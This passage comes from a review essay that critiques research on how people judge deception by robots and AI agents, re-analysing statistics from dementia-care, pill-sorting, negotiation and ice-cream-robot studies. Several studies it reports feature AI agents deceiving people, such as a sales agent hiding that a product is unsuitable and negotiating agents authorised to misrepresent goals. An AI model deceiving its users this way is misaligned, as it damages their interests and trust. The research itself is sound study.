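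Their best illustration comes from research on whether jurors believe children. Some studies had found children less credible than adults, some more credible, and some equally credible, but most had used only one child and one adult as witnesses. Wells and two other colleagues then showed mock jurors 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied much more within age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which explains why the earlier studies had contradicted each other.

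Wells and Windschitl also found that psychologists often overlook the problem. They described an experiment in which people gave directions to a man more often than to a woman, and asked for any flaws. Fewer than 15% of psychology faculty objected that there was only one man and one woman. When the description named them as Frank and Judy, 63% did. Naming the specific cases also makes it easier to see how narrow the result on robot deception is. The study found that people disapprove of secretly filming Alex more than of telling Maria that her husband will be home soon, which is much less surprising than a general finding that people disapprove of hidden state deception more than external state deception.

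Rosero and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the recording as a betrayal, as Danaher's theory predicts. But betrayal in Danaher's sense requires a thick relation, and Alex has only just met the robot. A simpler explanation is that people object to being secretly filmed where they are staying. Researchers could test this with a story in which the camera is hidden in a smoke alarm. If people disapproved just as much, the robot would explain little of their disapproval.

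Secret recording is a real concern whichever explanation is right. Rosero and colleagues cite a news report that test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken pictures of people in their homes, including on the toilet, and that some of the pictures ended up on social media. The manufacturer said the people had agreed to the image collection. As in Alex's story, much of the objection is to what the humans behind the machine did.

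### How to separate the type from the story

Rosero and colleagues call their study exploratory and acknowledge that using one story per type is a problem. They recommend writing several templates that could each be adapted to all three types with small changes. Maria's story could serve as one. In the external version, the robot would tell her that Steven will be home soon. In the superficial version, it would comfort her by claiming to miss Steven too. In the hidden version, it would secretly record her distress so that her doctor could adjust her care. Maria's dementia and the benevolent purpose would stay the same, so differences in approval would more likely be due to the type of deception.

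One template would not be enough, because people might object to a secret recording in a bedroom but not in a shop. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten stories can be enough if researchers choose them carefully and examine the result for each one. Simonsohn reanalysed a study in which 20 pairs of stories tested whether people think it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if the wrongdoing was intentional. On average, people did, but nearly half of the pairs showed no effect. The average also hides another possible explanation. The largest effect came from a story about a man who had cut himself on purpose, and participants may have wanted to reveal this to get him help, not to punish him.

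### Other surveys about robots and dementia

Approval of the lie to Maria may not extend to other ways of deceiving people with dementia. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 825 American adults with an average age of 64. Respondents were asked to imagine that they had dementia and that the person mainly responsible for supporting them let them believe an artificial companion was a real human. About 69% said they would be uncomfortable with this, including 44% who would be very uncomfortable. Discomfort was more common among people aged 65 or over (73%) than among younger people (64%).

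This may not conflict with the approval of Maria's robot, because the questions differ in at least three ways. Berridge and colleagues asked participants about being deceived themselves, whereas Rosero and colleagues asked them to judge the deception of someone else. In Berridge and colleagues' question, the false belief was about what the companion is, and the purpose was to relieve loneliness. Maria's robot lied about her husband's return to prevent immediate grief. People might accept that lie and still not want anyone to deceive them in this way. Researchers could test this by asking the same participants how they would feel about the lie if they were Maria.

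Smaller studies show similar concerns about a robot's identity. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, an older participant rejected giving the robot Pepper a family member's voice, saying, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." Yet in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, only 20 of 67 younger adults raised any ethical concern when asked an open question. Deception was among the most common concerns, but participants often set their objections aside if the robot seemed to help their relatives.

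Maria's story also leaves out an option that carers often have. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) describe Dresser's ranking of responses, which starts with distraction and redirection and treats outright lies as a last resort. The robot could have asked Maria to talk about Steven, which would have avoided both a lie and a painful reminder. Some people who approved of the lie may only have preferred it to the truth or silence.

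The story also ends after one answer, although Maria may well ask again the next day. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) notes that a comforting lie can become less effective with repetition, so a carer may need to keep inventing new ones. Participants who approved of one lie might not approve of a robot that invents a new excuse for Steven every evening.

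## False encouragement while learning to sort pills, swim or play a game

The robots that misled Maria, Alex and Anita had different motives, which makes the answers about them hard to compare. Cruz and colleagues kept the motive the same in all their stories. In each one, a teacher or opponent misleads a learner for the learner's own good, usually to keep them from giving up. The stories differ in how dangerous the task is and whether the learner is a child or an older adult.

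The design grew out of an earlier survey by some of the same researchers. That survey was for a project that, according to Penn State, aimed to have a robot reproduce an average human ethical choice. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people about an older adult learning to sort pills and a child playing a board game. People were much less willing to deceive the adult than the child when the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly, the child had lost five games in a row and both were frustrated (p < 0.0001). When each had made only one mistake, the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.055).

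Chen and colleagues also asked 22 ethics experts what five ethical theories would recommend. When the learner was doing badly, the experts' answers under four of the theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, were significantly stricter about false encouragement for pill sorting than for the board game. But the pill sorter was both older than the child playing the game and in more danger, so the survey couldn't separate the effects of age and risk. Cruz and colleagues therefore added a dangerous task for a child and the same board game for an older adult.

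### Two dangerous tasks and a board game

In the pill story, a 70-year-old is learning to sort their own medication. Sorting pills helps people stay independent, and it is also a common exercise for controlling movement in patients with Parkinson's disease. The training can be frustrating, and some patients refuse to continue out of embarrassment. The instructor can encourage the learner by falsely saying that they are doing well, but a sorting mistake could make the learner seriously ill.

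Young children aren't asked to sort medication, so the dangerous task for a child is a swimming lesson, in which the teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end. In the other two stories, a child or an older adult plays Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The opponent can let the other player win by making bad moves that look like mistakes, or can let them break the rules.

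Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the two dangerous tasks don't match. The instructor may lie about the pills many times without the patient noticing, whereas the swimming teacher lies once and the child finds out on hitting the water. One lie is also false praise, while the other is a promise the teacher means to break. People might judge the pill and swimming stories differently for any of these reasons. Only the board game scenario varies the learner's age while keeping the task the same.

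### Three surveys and five predictions

The first survey, on 31 January 2023, described a human deceiver. The second, on 19 February, described a robot. The third, on 27 February, also described a robot and added videos to every story except the swimming lesson. Each survey recruited 100 Americans through Mechanical Turk, from a pool that the company CloudResearch had screened for attentiveness. The researchers kept 86, 82 and 78 of them, respectively.

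The paper is undated but cites work from March 2024, so it must be from that year or later. Arkin's online list of publications, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, has entries up to April 2026 but does not include the paper.

Before collecting the data, Cruz and colleagues registered five predictions:

1. Most people will oppose deception in the dangerous tasks.
2. Most people will accept occasional deception in the game.
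3. In the dangerous tasks, people will be more willing to deceive a frustrated older adult than a frustrated child.
4. In the dangerous tasks, people will be more willing to deceive a child than an older adult if the learner is calm and doing well.
5. In the game, the learner's age will make no difference.

Everyone judged all four stories, answering several yes-or-no questions about each because the researchers varied the learner's mood and performance. The table combines these answers.

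| Answers that accepted deception | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pills, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video of this story) |
| Game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

The first prediction held in all three surveys. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of this result because they treat every answer as if it came from a different person, but the majorities are large enough to hold up under a stricter test. The smallest majority, the 67% who opposed the swimming lie in the third survey, is three standard errors above half even if each of the 78 participants counts only once.

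The second prediction had less support. Most answers accepted a human's deception in both versions of the game, but a significant majority accepted a robot's deception only in the text survey's version with an older adult as the opponent. That majority, 60% of 246 answers, came from 82 people who answered three questions each. If each person counts once, the p-value rises from 0.0008 to about 0.03, above the researchers' threshold of 0.025. Cruz and colleagues do not report the confidence ratings they collected, so it is unclear whether the nearly even split over the child's game comes from two confident groups or from many hesitant people.

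In every survey, the same participants were more willing to deceive an older adult learning to play the game than one learning to sort pills, by 29 to 46 percentage points. The tasks differ in other ways, but the participants' written explanations suggest that risk was a large part of the reason.

### What people wrote

In all three surveys, people who ruled out any false encouragement with pills most often said that a mistake could cause serious harm or death. This reason came from 48% of them when the instructor was a human, 61% when it was a robot in text and 65% when it was a robot on video.

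The objections to the swimming lie depended more on who told it. With a human teacher, 38% of objectors called the method cruel or traumatic, and as many said the child might stop trusting adults. Only 8% mentioned a risk of death, and another 8% said safety came first. With a robot teacher, 32% of objectors in one survey and 40% in the other mentioned the risk of death, and far fewer mentioned trauma. Perhaps readers assumed that a human teacher would jump in if the child went under, and were less sure that a robot would or could. If so, some were judging the robot's ability to rescue a child rather than its honesty. Mentioning a lifeguard in the scenario would have removed that doubt.

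People who accepted deception in the game mostly wrote that it would let the other player have fun, or that it was only a game. Some objectors thought that losing on purpose would insult or patronise the older player. When the other player was a child, objectors worried that the child wouldn't learn to play well or lose gracefully. The percentages for these reasons come from small groups. For example, 47% of objectors feared for the child's character when a human lost on purpose, but that was probably seven people out of 15.

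Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Robot Do?*, gave the same stories to six language models from 2023 and compared their recommendations with those of the 82 people in the robot text survey. Almost all the models' answers agreed with the human majority that the robot should not lie in the dangerous tasks, although two models refused to answer some or all of the questions. In the games, most of the models were stricter than people. GPT-4 came closest to the human majority and disagreed with it only about whether the robot should lose on purpose after a child makes a poor move. Only 44 of the 82 people (54%) opposed this if the child was calm, and 43 (52%) if the child was frustrated, so a second sample of people could easily have agreed with GPT-4.

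Participants rarely mentioned the learner's mood in their explanations. Across the three surveys, only one person mentioned it when writing about the pills. Yet mood clearly affected some of the yes-or-no answers, especially about swimming. Participants explained their answers only once per story, after answering all its questions, so they had little reason to explain why they said yes to one question and no to another.

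### A calm child and a calm adult

The fourth prediction held in all three surveys. In the robot text survey, 8 people would deceive both the calm child and the calm older adult, and 45 would deceive neither. Another 24 accepted only the lie to the child, and 5 accepted only the lie to the adult.

Cruz and colleagues analysed these answers with McNemar's test, which is designed for two yes-or-no answers from the same person. The test ignores people who gave the same answer twice, because they don't favour either case. If the two lies were equally acceptable, the other 29 people should have split about evenly. The test measures how far they were from an even split by squaring the difference between the two groups and dividing by their total:

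(24 − 5)² / (24 + 5) = 361 / 29 ≈ 12.4

A test statistic of 12.4 or more would occur by chance only about 0.04% of the time (p = 0.0004). The split was 26 to 7 for a human deceiver and 18 to 3 in the video survey. This is the most reliable comparison in the paper because each person counts once and is compared with themselves, and three separate groups gave the same result.

It is less clear that age explains it. Readers can use the published counts to calculate how many people accepted each lie in three of the situations:

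| Situation | Task | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, doing well | Pills | 27% | 16% | 24% |
| Calm, doing well | Swimming | 49% | 39% | 44% |
| Frustrated, doing well | Pills | 28% | 23% | 41% |
| Frustrated, doing well | Swimming | 28% | 15% | 31% |
| Frustrated, doing badly | Pills | 18% | 12% | 35% |
| Frustrated, doing badly | Swimming | 15% | 11% | 26% |

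People accepted the lie to the child learning to swim more often than the lie to the adult only when the learner was calm. If they simply found it more acceptable to deceive children, they should have shown this preference in every situation. When the learner was frustrated, slightly more people accepted deceiving the adult in five of the six comparisons, and the other was evenly split. These differences were in the direction of the third prediction, but none was significant. Each test depended on the 13 to 30 people who answered the two questions differently, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

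The usefulness of the lie may explain the result better. A calm adult who is sorting pills well hardly needs false encouragement, but a calm child still has to jump into the water, and the promise may persuade them to. "Doing well" also seems to have meant something different in the swimming story. In one version, as Rogers and colleagues describe it, the child is calm and the robot is confident. People may have taken this to mean that the child was ready to swim and that the lie was fairly safe. In the robot text survey, this version accounted for 32 of the 60 answers that accepted the swimming lie.

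The game is a better test of age, and Cruz and colleagues conclude that age almost never made a significant difference in it. They marked two of their nine comparisons as significant, but only one (p = 0.011) meets their threshold of 0.025. Two of the other p-values, both from the human survey, don't match the counts beside them. They should be about 0.26 and 0.19 instead of 0.80 and 0.69, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

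With a human opponent, however, more people accepted deceiving only the child than only the older adult in all three situations. With a robot described in text, the reverse was true in all three. The differences in the video survey had no consistent direction. Age may therefore matter in the game after all, but in opposite ways for human and robot deceivers.

### Do people judge robots and humans alike?

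Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's deception in these scenarios similarly to a human's. But they also write that human deception was significantly more acceptable in the games. They base this on finding a significant majority who accepted deception by the human but, in most cases, not by the robot. They report no test that directly compares the surveys, though the published counts allow a rough comparison.

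In the pill-sorting scenario, people accepted a human's lie in 147 of 613 answers and a robot's in 81 of 573, a gap of about 10 percentage points. As in the rescue study, the uncertainty depends on how closely each person's answers agree. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.3 points, and the gap would be more than four standard errors. If each person counts only once (86 for the human, 82 for the robot), the standard error is 6 points and the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant.

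The truth must be somewhere in between. With about seven answers per person, the gap is statistically significant at the usual level if the average correlation between one person's answers is below roughly 0.66. Correcting for comparisons on all four stories lowers that limit to about 0.34. Cruz and colleagues have posted their data online, so other researchers could calculate the correlation and find out why the human survey has 613 answers about pills, when seven from each of 86 people would make only 602.

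| Story | Human minus robot, both in text | Standard errors if all answers are independent | Standard errors if each person counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pills | 10 points | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Swimming | 10 points | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Game, older adult | 2 points | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Game, child | 21 points | 4.8 | 2.8 |

The gap for the child's game is significant even on the strictest count (p ≈ 0.005), so the data don't support a general claim that people judge human and robot deceivers alike.

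These calculations allow for chance, but not for other differences between the surveys, which random assignment would have evened out. The first survey went online on a Tuesday and the second on a Sunday, when different people may be looking for online work. The researchers also excluded people whose written explanations didn't address the stories: 14 in the first survey, 18 in the second and 22 in the third.

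Answers to the swimming story suggest how much such differences could matter. Both robot surveys presented it in text alone, yet 18% of answers accepted the lie in one survey and 33% in the other. That 15-point gap is larger than the gap between human and robot deceivers for either dangerous task. Chance, differences between the participants, or watching videos of the other stories could explain it. In the text survey, 38% of those who ruled out lying about the pills wrote that a robot must always tell the truth, compared with 4% who gave a similar reason in the video survey. The text survey may have attracted more people who object to any lie by a machine. In the video survey, people accepted the robot's lies in the dangerous tasks about as often as the first group had accepted a human's.

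The difference over the child's game is more convincing, because acceptance was 51% in both robot surveys, compared with 71% for a human. But the human figure comes from a single survey and needs replication. The difference may exist because adults often lose to children on purpose, and people see this as a normal part of playing with a child.

The answers in each situation fit this explanation. When the child was playing well, about 69% of people accepted a human losing on purpose and between 45% and 48% accepted a robot doing so, whether the child was calm or upset. When the child was upset and playing badly, acceptance rose to about 60% for the robot in both surveys and to 75% for the human. People may expect a better reason for losing on purpose from a machine than from an adult.

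### What the videos may have changed

Cruz and colleagues report that the videos made people less accepting of a robot's deception in the games, but their figures are inconsistent. In the text of the paper, 37% rejected deception by a human, 37% by a robot described in writing, and 62% by a robot on video. The counts in their table give 33%, 45% and 49%. The table is probably right, because the counts for individual situations elsewhere in the paper add up to almost exactly the same totals.

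The correction reduces the apparent effect of the videos from 25 points to 4. All of the change comes from the game with an older adult, where acceptance fell from 60% to 52%. Cruz and colleagues point out that 60% is significantly above half and 52% is not. But the two figures don't differ significantly from each other, even if every answer is treated as independent. The researchers acknowledge that the result could be spurious.

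Videos might still influence people in ways that text can't. Someone who reads about a robot may picture anything from a toy to a lifelike android, and can't see how upset a learner is. Seeing the learner's frustration could explain why acceptance of the robot's lie to a frustrated adult who was doing badly rose from 12% in the text survey to 35% in the video survey, while acceptance for the calm adult rose only from 16% to 24%. But acceptance of lying to a frustrated child in the swimming story also rose by about 15 points, and nobody saw a video of that child. The researchers therefore can't attribute the increase to the pill videos without first explaining the increase for swimming.

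The videos also created new problems. The third survey took 31 minutes on average, about twice as long as the second, but paid the same $2, which is less than $4 an hour. The researchers rejected between 27% and 34% of its written explanations, depending on the story, compared with 9% to 12% in the robot text survey. If tired or bored participants wrote worse explanations, they may also have answered the yes-or-no questions less carefully.

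The three surveys also lack a video of a human deceiver, so they can't show whether people react to seeing a robot or just to seeing the learner. Researchers could test this by filming the same scenes with a human instructor and, in a single survey, randomly assigning participants to read about or watch either a human or a robot.

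## Deception that participants meet in person

Cruz and colleagues' videos brought participants closer to the robot, but they still watched it mislead somebody else. The best way to check scenario answers against real reactions would be to randomly assign people to read about a lie or hear the same lie from a robot, then ask both groups whether it was acceptable. The closest experiments each do only part of this. In some, a machine misleads the participants themselves. In others, participants decide how far a machine may mislead someone else, or judge a robot that is in the room with them.

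### An ice-cream cone that dodges the hand

In a street routine, Turkish ice-cream sellers offer a cone on a long rod, pull it away as the customer reaches for it, and hand it over after several feints. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same. They attached a 55 cm rod to the arm and used magnets to hold an imitation cone at the tip. A sensor tracked the participant's hand so that the robot could move the cone away in time.

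The robot performed five tricks in a fixed order. It bounced the cone from side to side, twisted it away from the person's hand, swung it off in a large arc, led the hand round in a circle, and finally waved the cone out of reach before holding it out again. The robot misleads people by seeming to offer the cone when it is about to pull it back, which requires no false statement.

Kim and colleagues recruited 91 unpaid participants, with an average age of 28, and lost one person's data to an equipment failure. They told participants that the study was about robots handing objects to people, and didn't mention any tricks. Everyone received the cone twice, once directly and once with the tricks, in random order. Each participant saw one version of the routine, either short, medium or long.

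After each handover, participants rated the robot and their own experience on seven-point scales. The table shows the direction of each change and its effect size, partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in the ratings that the type of handover accounts for, after setting aside stable differences between people. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Measure | With the tricks | Partial eta squared |
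|---|---|---|
| How deceptive the robot seemed | Higher | 0.52 |
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Challenge | Higher | 0.56 |
| The robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| The participant's own sense of competence | Lower | 0.62 |
| Trust in the robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Feeling of safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Trust in its transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Trust in its benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
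| Trust in its ethics | Lower | 0.15 |

All of these changes are statistically significant, and all but one are large by the usual convention. However, partial eta squared depends on how consistently people changed their answers as well as by how much, so a shift of half a point can count as large if nearly everyone makes it. Assuming the changes followed a bell curve, the published test statistics suggest that about four in five participants enjoyed the tricks more than the plain handover and about two in three trusted the robot's ethics less afterwards, so many people must have done both.

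Asking participants only whether they approved would not have revealed the loss of trust. The drop in benevolence is unexpected, given the evidence that prosocial lies raise trust in the liar's good will. One possible reason is that nobody told participants why the robot was teasing them. A scenario can state that a robot means well, but these participants had to infer its motive from its movements.

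It is less certain that deception caused all of these changes. The tricks also made the robot faster, less predictable and harder to take the cone from. People may feel less safe near a long, swinging rod even without any deception, and people who keep missing a cone will feel less competent. Kim and colleagues could separate these effects by adding a third handover in which the robot announces that it will dance with the cone, makes the same movements, and then hands it over.

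They conclude that whether there are tricks matters more than how long they last, because the three versions of the routine did not differ significantly on any of 13 measures. With only about 30 people per version, though, the study would miss a medium-sized difference about half the time. The results on money are also unclear. In the group with the longest routine, people would pay an average of $9.87 for an ice cream from the trickster and $4.59 from the plain robot (p = 0.01), but there was no difference overall. Chance could have greatly influenced these figures, since the three groups valued the plain handover at $8.06, $4.51 and $4.59 even though it was the same for everyone.

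### A robot that miscounts

The ice-cream robot eventually offers people what they came for, but in an earlier experiment, a humanoid robot called Robovie denied people a prize they had earned. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates spend 15 minutes with Robovie and then interviewed each of them for 50 minutes.

After some small talk, Robovie invited the student to a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding at least seven objects in the room within two minutes. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), all of the students found enough objects, but Robovie told them they had found only five. Most of them argued, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*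 that the robot answered one challenge with "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

In the interviews, 26 of the 40 students (65%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a human, but more accountable than a vending machine. Readers of the hotel story, by contrast, blamed the robot receptionist about as much as the human one.

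The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kneer's participants each read about one receptionist, so they had no reason to compare a robot with a human. Kahn and colleagues' participants compared the robot they had met with an imagined human and an imagined machine, and direct comparison encourages people to make a distinction. The Robovie experiment also lacks a real human baseline, because no participants met a person who miscounted the objects and insisted on the wrong score.

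The students also had to decide what had happened. Kneer's readers knew that the receptionist thought the manager was in, while the students knew only that Robovie's score was wrong. The university calls the error a miscount, but Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* calls it a lie. A student who thought Robovie had a faulty camera and one who thought it was cheating might both have held it partly accountable, for different reasons. The 65% figure therefore measures blame after a false statement, not necessarily after a deception.

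The dispute did not turn most students against Robovie. Live Science reports that 63% said they could generally trust it and 78% would forgive it if it upset them. Robovie had begun the session by making friends with them over a chat about bonsai trees, and readers of a short scenario have no such history with the robot. Ackerman reports that half of the students thought Robovie was conscious, although only about 30% thought it had emotions. Telling readers that a robot has no feelings, as the scenario about Anita does, removes a belief that some people would bring to a real encounter.

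### Four weeks with an expressive robot

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, 14 residents of two retirement villages each completed eight sessions with the humanoid robot Pepper over four weeks. Each session lasted five to eight minutes, and Pepper talked about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. For ten of the residents, Pepper showed emotion in half of the sessions. For instance, it spoke faster and at a higher pitch when it was "happy" and lowered its head when it was "sad". The other four residents had only sessions in which Pepper was neutral.

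At the end, the experimenter explained that a robot deceives its user emotionally when it displays emotions that may give the user a wrong idea of its abilities. Three residents, all among the ten who had seen the emotional behaviour, said that Pepper had been deceptive. They make up 21% of the whole group, but their 30% share of those ten is more relevant. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. All three found the deception acceptable, because without it Pepper would have seemed too much like a machine and been unpleasant to talk to.

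The other residents mostly explained that they knew Pepper was a machine. They seem to have answered whether it had fooled them rather than whether its behaviour could mislead someone. Participants in Rosero and colleagues' study read about the shop robot's complaint as outsiders, and more than half called it deceptive. A robot that displays emotions could be deceptive in the onlooker's sense, because it might mislead someone, even if it doesn't fool the person it is interacting with.

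People's own reports of being deceived are also incomplete, because anyone who is still deceived cannot report it. Both residents who became highly attached to Pepper were among the three who called it deceptive. This suggests that people can recognise a display as false and still be moved by it, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

The researchers also looked for indirect signs of deception in questionnaires. Residents who had met the expressive robot saw it as more of a social being than the control group did (p = 0.046). This was the only significant difference on 13 measures. If the measures were independent, at least one such result would appear by chance about half the time. The ten residents rated Pepper no differently after its emotional sessions than after its neutral ones.

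### Setting the rules for a negotiating agent

People may also change their minds about deception after seeing how others behave. In the first experiment in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020), 741 people imagined a negotiation that mattered to them, such as buying a house. Some imagined negotiating themselves, while others imagined programming an AI agent to negotiate for them. All rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Ten of the tactics made up a deception scale, which covered misrepresenting one's goals, withholding information, and using anger or disappointment to win concessions.

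People who imagined using an agent accepted more deception, averaging 4.17 on this scale, than those who imagined negotiating in person, who averaged 3.86 (p = 0.001), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This surprised the researchers, because de Melo and colleagues had found that people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. People with more negotiating experience also accepted more deception, but mainly when they imagined negotiating themselves. In a second survey, of 173 people, those with more negative negotiating experiences accepted more deception than others with a similar amount of experience.

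These surveys relied on the experience people remembered, so the researchers could not tell whether it had caused their views. In the third experiment, the researchers provided the experience. Participants set the rules for an agent that would negotiate with another person on their behalf, with a chance to win real money. Before sending the agent out, they negotiated online for ten minutes with another agent and could then change the rules. The researchers had secretly assigned them an opponent that made either tough or fair offers and used either nice or nasty language.

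People who had negotiated against a tough agent were more willing to let their own agent deceive. The opposing agent's politeness made no significant difference. The tough agent had not lied to anyone, so participants weren't simply copying deception they had seen. They may have been retaliating, or they may have decided that negotiation is harsh and that honesty would put them at a disadvantage.

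This study comes closest to directly comparing imagined and experienced cases, because people answered the same questions before and after a real negotiation. One short encounter shifted their answers, so what people say about a scenario at home may not be settled. In a summary for the British Psychological Society, Young quotes the researchers' view that meeting tough negotiators is enough to make people "forsake their qualms and embrace deception".

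That wording exaggerates the change. Across all four kinds of opponent, the average score on the seven-point deception scale rose from 3.99 to 4.18, which is still close to the midpoint. Unless the fair opponents made people noticeably more honest, the average change among people with tough opponents cannot have been much more than half a point. Answers also varied more after the negotiation than before, with the standard deviation rising from 1.26 to 1.52.

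### The same robot on screen and in the room

In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) varied how participants met a robot and kept its story the same, whereas Mell and colleagues varied participants' prior experiences. A small humanoid robot called Nao told a version of the trolley problem in which it chose not to divert a train in a coal mine, and four miners died instead of one. In one condition, it added that it felt guilty and ashamed. Participants then rated how much blame and punishment it deserved.

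In two online studies, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot Nao on video. In a third, 106 people in the Netherlands sat alone in a room with it while a hidden experimenter controlled what it said. Lee and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to want to punish a robot online than in person. If this is right and extends to deception, surveys may overstate how harshly people would treat a lying robot face to face.

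The evidence that people wanted less punishment in the laboratory than online is indirect. The researchers' main tests instead examined whether people who saw more feeling or intelligence in the robot blamed it more or wanted it punished more. These perceptions helped to predict punishment in the online studies but not in the laboratory. Even online, people wanted little punishment, with averages of 2.64 and 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7.

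The groups also differed in other ways, because researchers did not randomly assign people to the video or the laboratory. In the laboratory, 67% said they would have diverted the train themselves, compared with 35% of the Americans and 25% of the online Dutch group. With a gap that large, either the groups had very different moral views, the robot's presence also affected people's own choices, or researchers recorded the answers differently. Any of these would make the punishment comparison harder to interpret.

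The experiment also involved no real wrong. The laboratory participants met a real robot, but the dead miners were fictional, as was Maria's husband. The experiment therefore tests whether a robot's presence matters, while participants in the Robovie study faced both a robot and a real loss.

### Readers know more than users do

Most people who meet a deceptive AI will do so in a text conversation. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 people who each had one conversation with an AI agent whose goals partly conflicted with theirs. In two of the five situations, the participant played a job candidate negotiating with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the agent had a reason to mislead. For example, a sales agent could earn more by hiding that a product didn't suit the customer, and a health organisation's agent had the goal of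 playing down travel restrictions to prevent panic.

The researchers asked participants how truthful the agent seemed, but not whether its behaviour was acceptable. For some participants, they occasionally displayed the agent's private reasoning during the conversation. In four of the five situations, participants who could see this reasoning rated the agent as less truthful. In the sales and health situations, a language model scoring the same conversations rated the agent as more truthful when its reasoning was visible.

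Readers in scenario studies are always in the position of the people who saw the reasoning. A customer who sees only the sales agent's friendly messages may have no complaint, while a reader who learns about the commission objects at once. Neither is mistaken about the agent's behaviour, but researchers can't use a survey of readers to predict how satisfied customers will be if they never find out.

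The result is tentative because each situation had 58 participants spread across five versions of the agent, and the researchers' method for estimating causes doesn't test individual effects for statistical significance. Participants were also role-playing, so they didn't face real consequences such as losing a job offer or catching a disease.

Cohen and colleagues also ran 2,000 conversations in which a language model played the human. In the hiring negotiations, the simulated users' personalities affected the outcome most. With real people, the agent's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. In the sales situation, visible reasoning lowered the scoring model's truthfulness ratings in the simulations but raised them in the conversations with people. Researchers therefore can't rely on simulated participants to learn how people react to deception.

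### Judging an act and predicting a reaction

Mell and colleagues write that what people say they will decide and what they actually decide are "rarely aligned", especially in negotiation. People use tactics that they would not endorse if asked. Scenario studies can still be useful, because this gap affects some survey questions much more than others.

Sarkadi and colleagues asked people for a prediction about acquiring an AI worker's services, and Berridge and colleagues asked for one about mistaking an artificial companion for a human. Either prediction could be wrong. The ice-cream robot's audience enjoyed a routine that also made them feel less safe, a mixture of reactions that few people would have predicted from a description.

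A participant who is asked "Was it acceptable for the robot to tell Maria that?" is judging someone else's conduct. The participant makes this judgement while reading, and it includes no prediction that later events could prove wrong. People make similar judgements in ordinary life when they read about a company's chatbot in the news, complain to a care home about its robot, or support a law. They usually learn about the case from a description and are usually neither the deceiver nor the target, so a scenario is a fairly natural way to test such judgements.

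Even so, a judgement about others can change after direct experience, as it did after the tough negotiation. Scenario answers best predict how onlookers react when they first hear about a case. They are less reliable for predicting what the same people would think after living with the machine, and least reliable for predicting how the target of the deception would feel or behave.

When participants in the rescue study judged whether a lie was still fine if the teammate would find out, they also had to guess how the teammate would react.

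### How far researchers may deceive participants

Researchers usually have to deceive participants to study how they react to a deceptive machine. Kim and colleagues could not warn participants about the tricks without spoiling them. Kahn and colleagues rigged a game and hid the person controlling Robovie. An experimenter also prompted Pepper from out of sight. Participants who thought they were judging an independent machine were partly judging behavior that the research team controlled.

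Ethics committees therefore review such studies in advance. The university boards that approved the experiments with the ice-cream robot, Pepper, the negotiating agents and the conflicted chatbots had to consider that participants could not give fully informed consent, because they didn't know everything that would happen. Researchers can partly make up for this by explaining the study's real purpose afterwards, in a debriefing. Cohen and colleagues debriefed all their participants. The researchers who worked with Pepper also gave each resident a photograph of themselves with the robot and a way to arrange another visit, in case they had grown fond of it.

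These precautions limit what the experiments can test. At worst, the machines withheld an ice cream cone, denied someone a $20 prize, drove a hard bargain or feigned a mood. The hypothetical scenarios involve a bereaved woman, a child in deep water and a patient's pills. Researchers may learn little about such cases from harmless tricks, because people might enjoy being fooled about an ice cream but be furious about being fooled about their medication.

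The limit is strictest for people with dementia, whom the debate is most often about. The team that worked with Pepper wanted to learn what would be safe for them, but deliberately began with healthy older adults, kept the emotional display mild, and excluded the data of two people who scored poorly on a memory and reasoning test. Maria could not have taken part, because she could not have given informed consent and a debriefing about her husband would have caused the distress the robot's lie was meant to prevent.

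Simulation partly gets around this problem. Kim and colleagues cite *Lying About Lying* (2023), in which Rogers, Webber and Howard studied how a robot might win back trust after deceiving someone during a simulated emergency drive. A driving simulator can make a lie feel urgent without putting anyone on a road. But participants know that nobody will die if they arrive late, so they still have to imagine the emergency, as they would in a written scenario.

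## What changes the answer from one study to another

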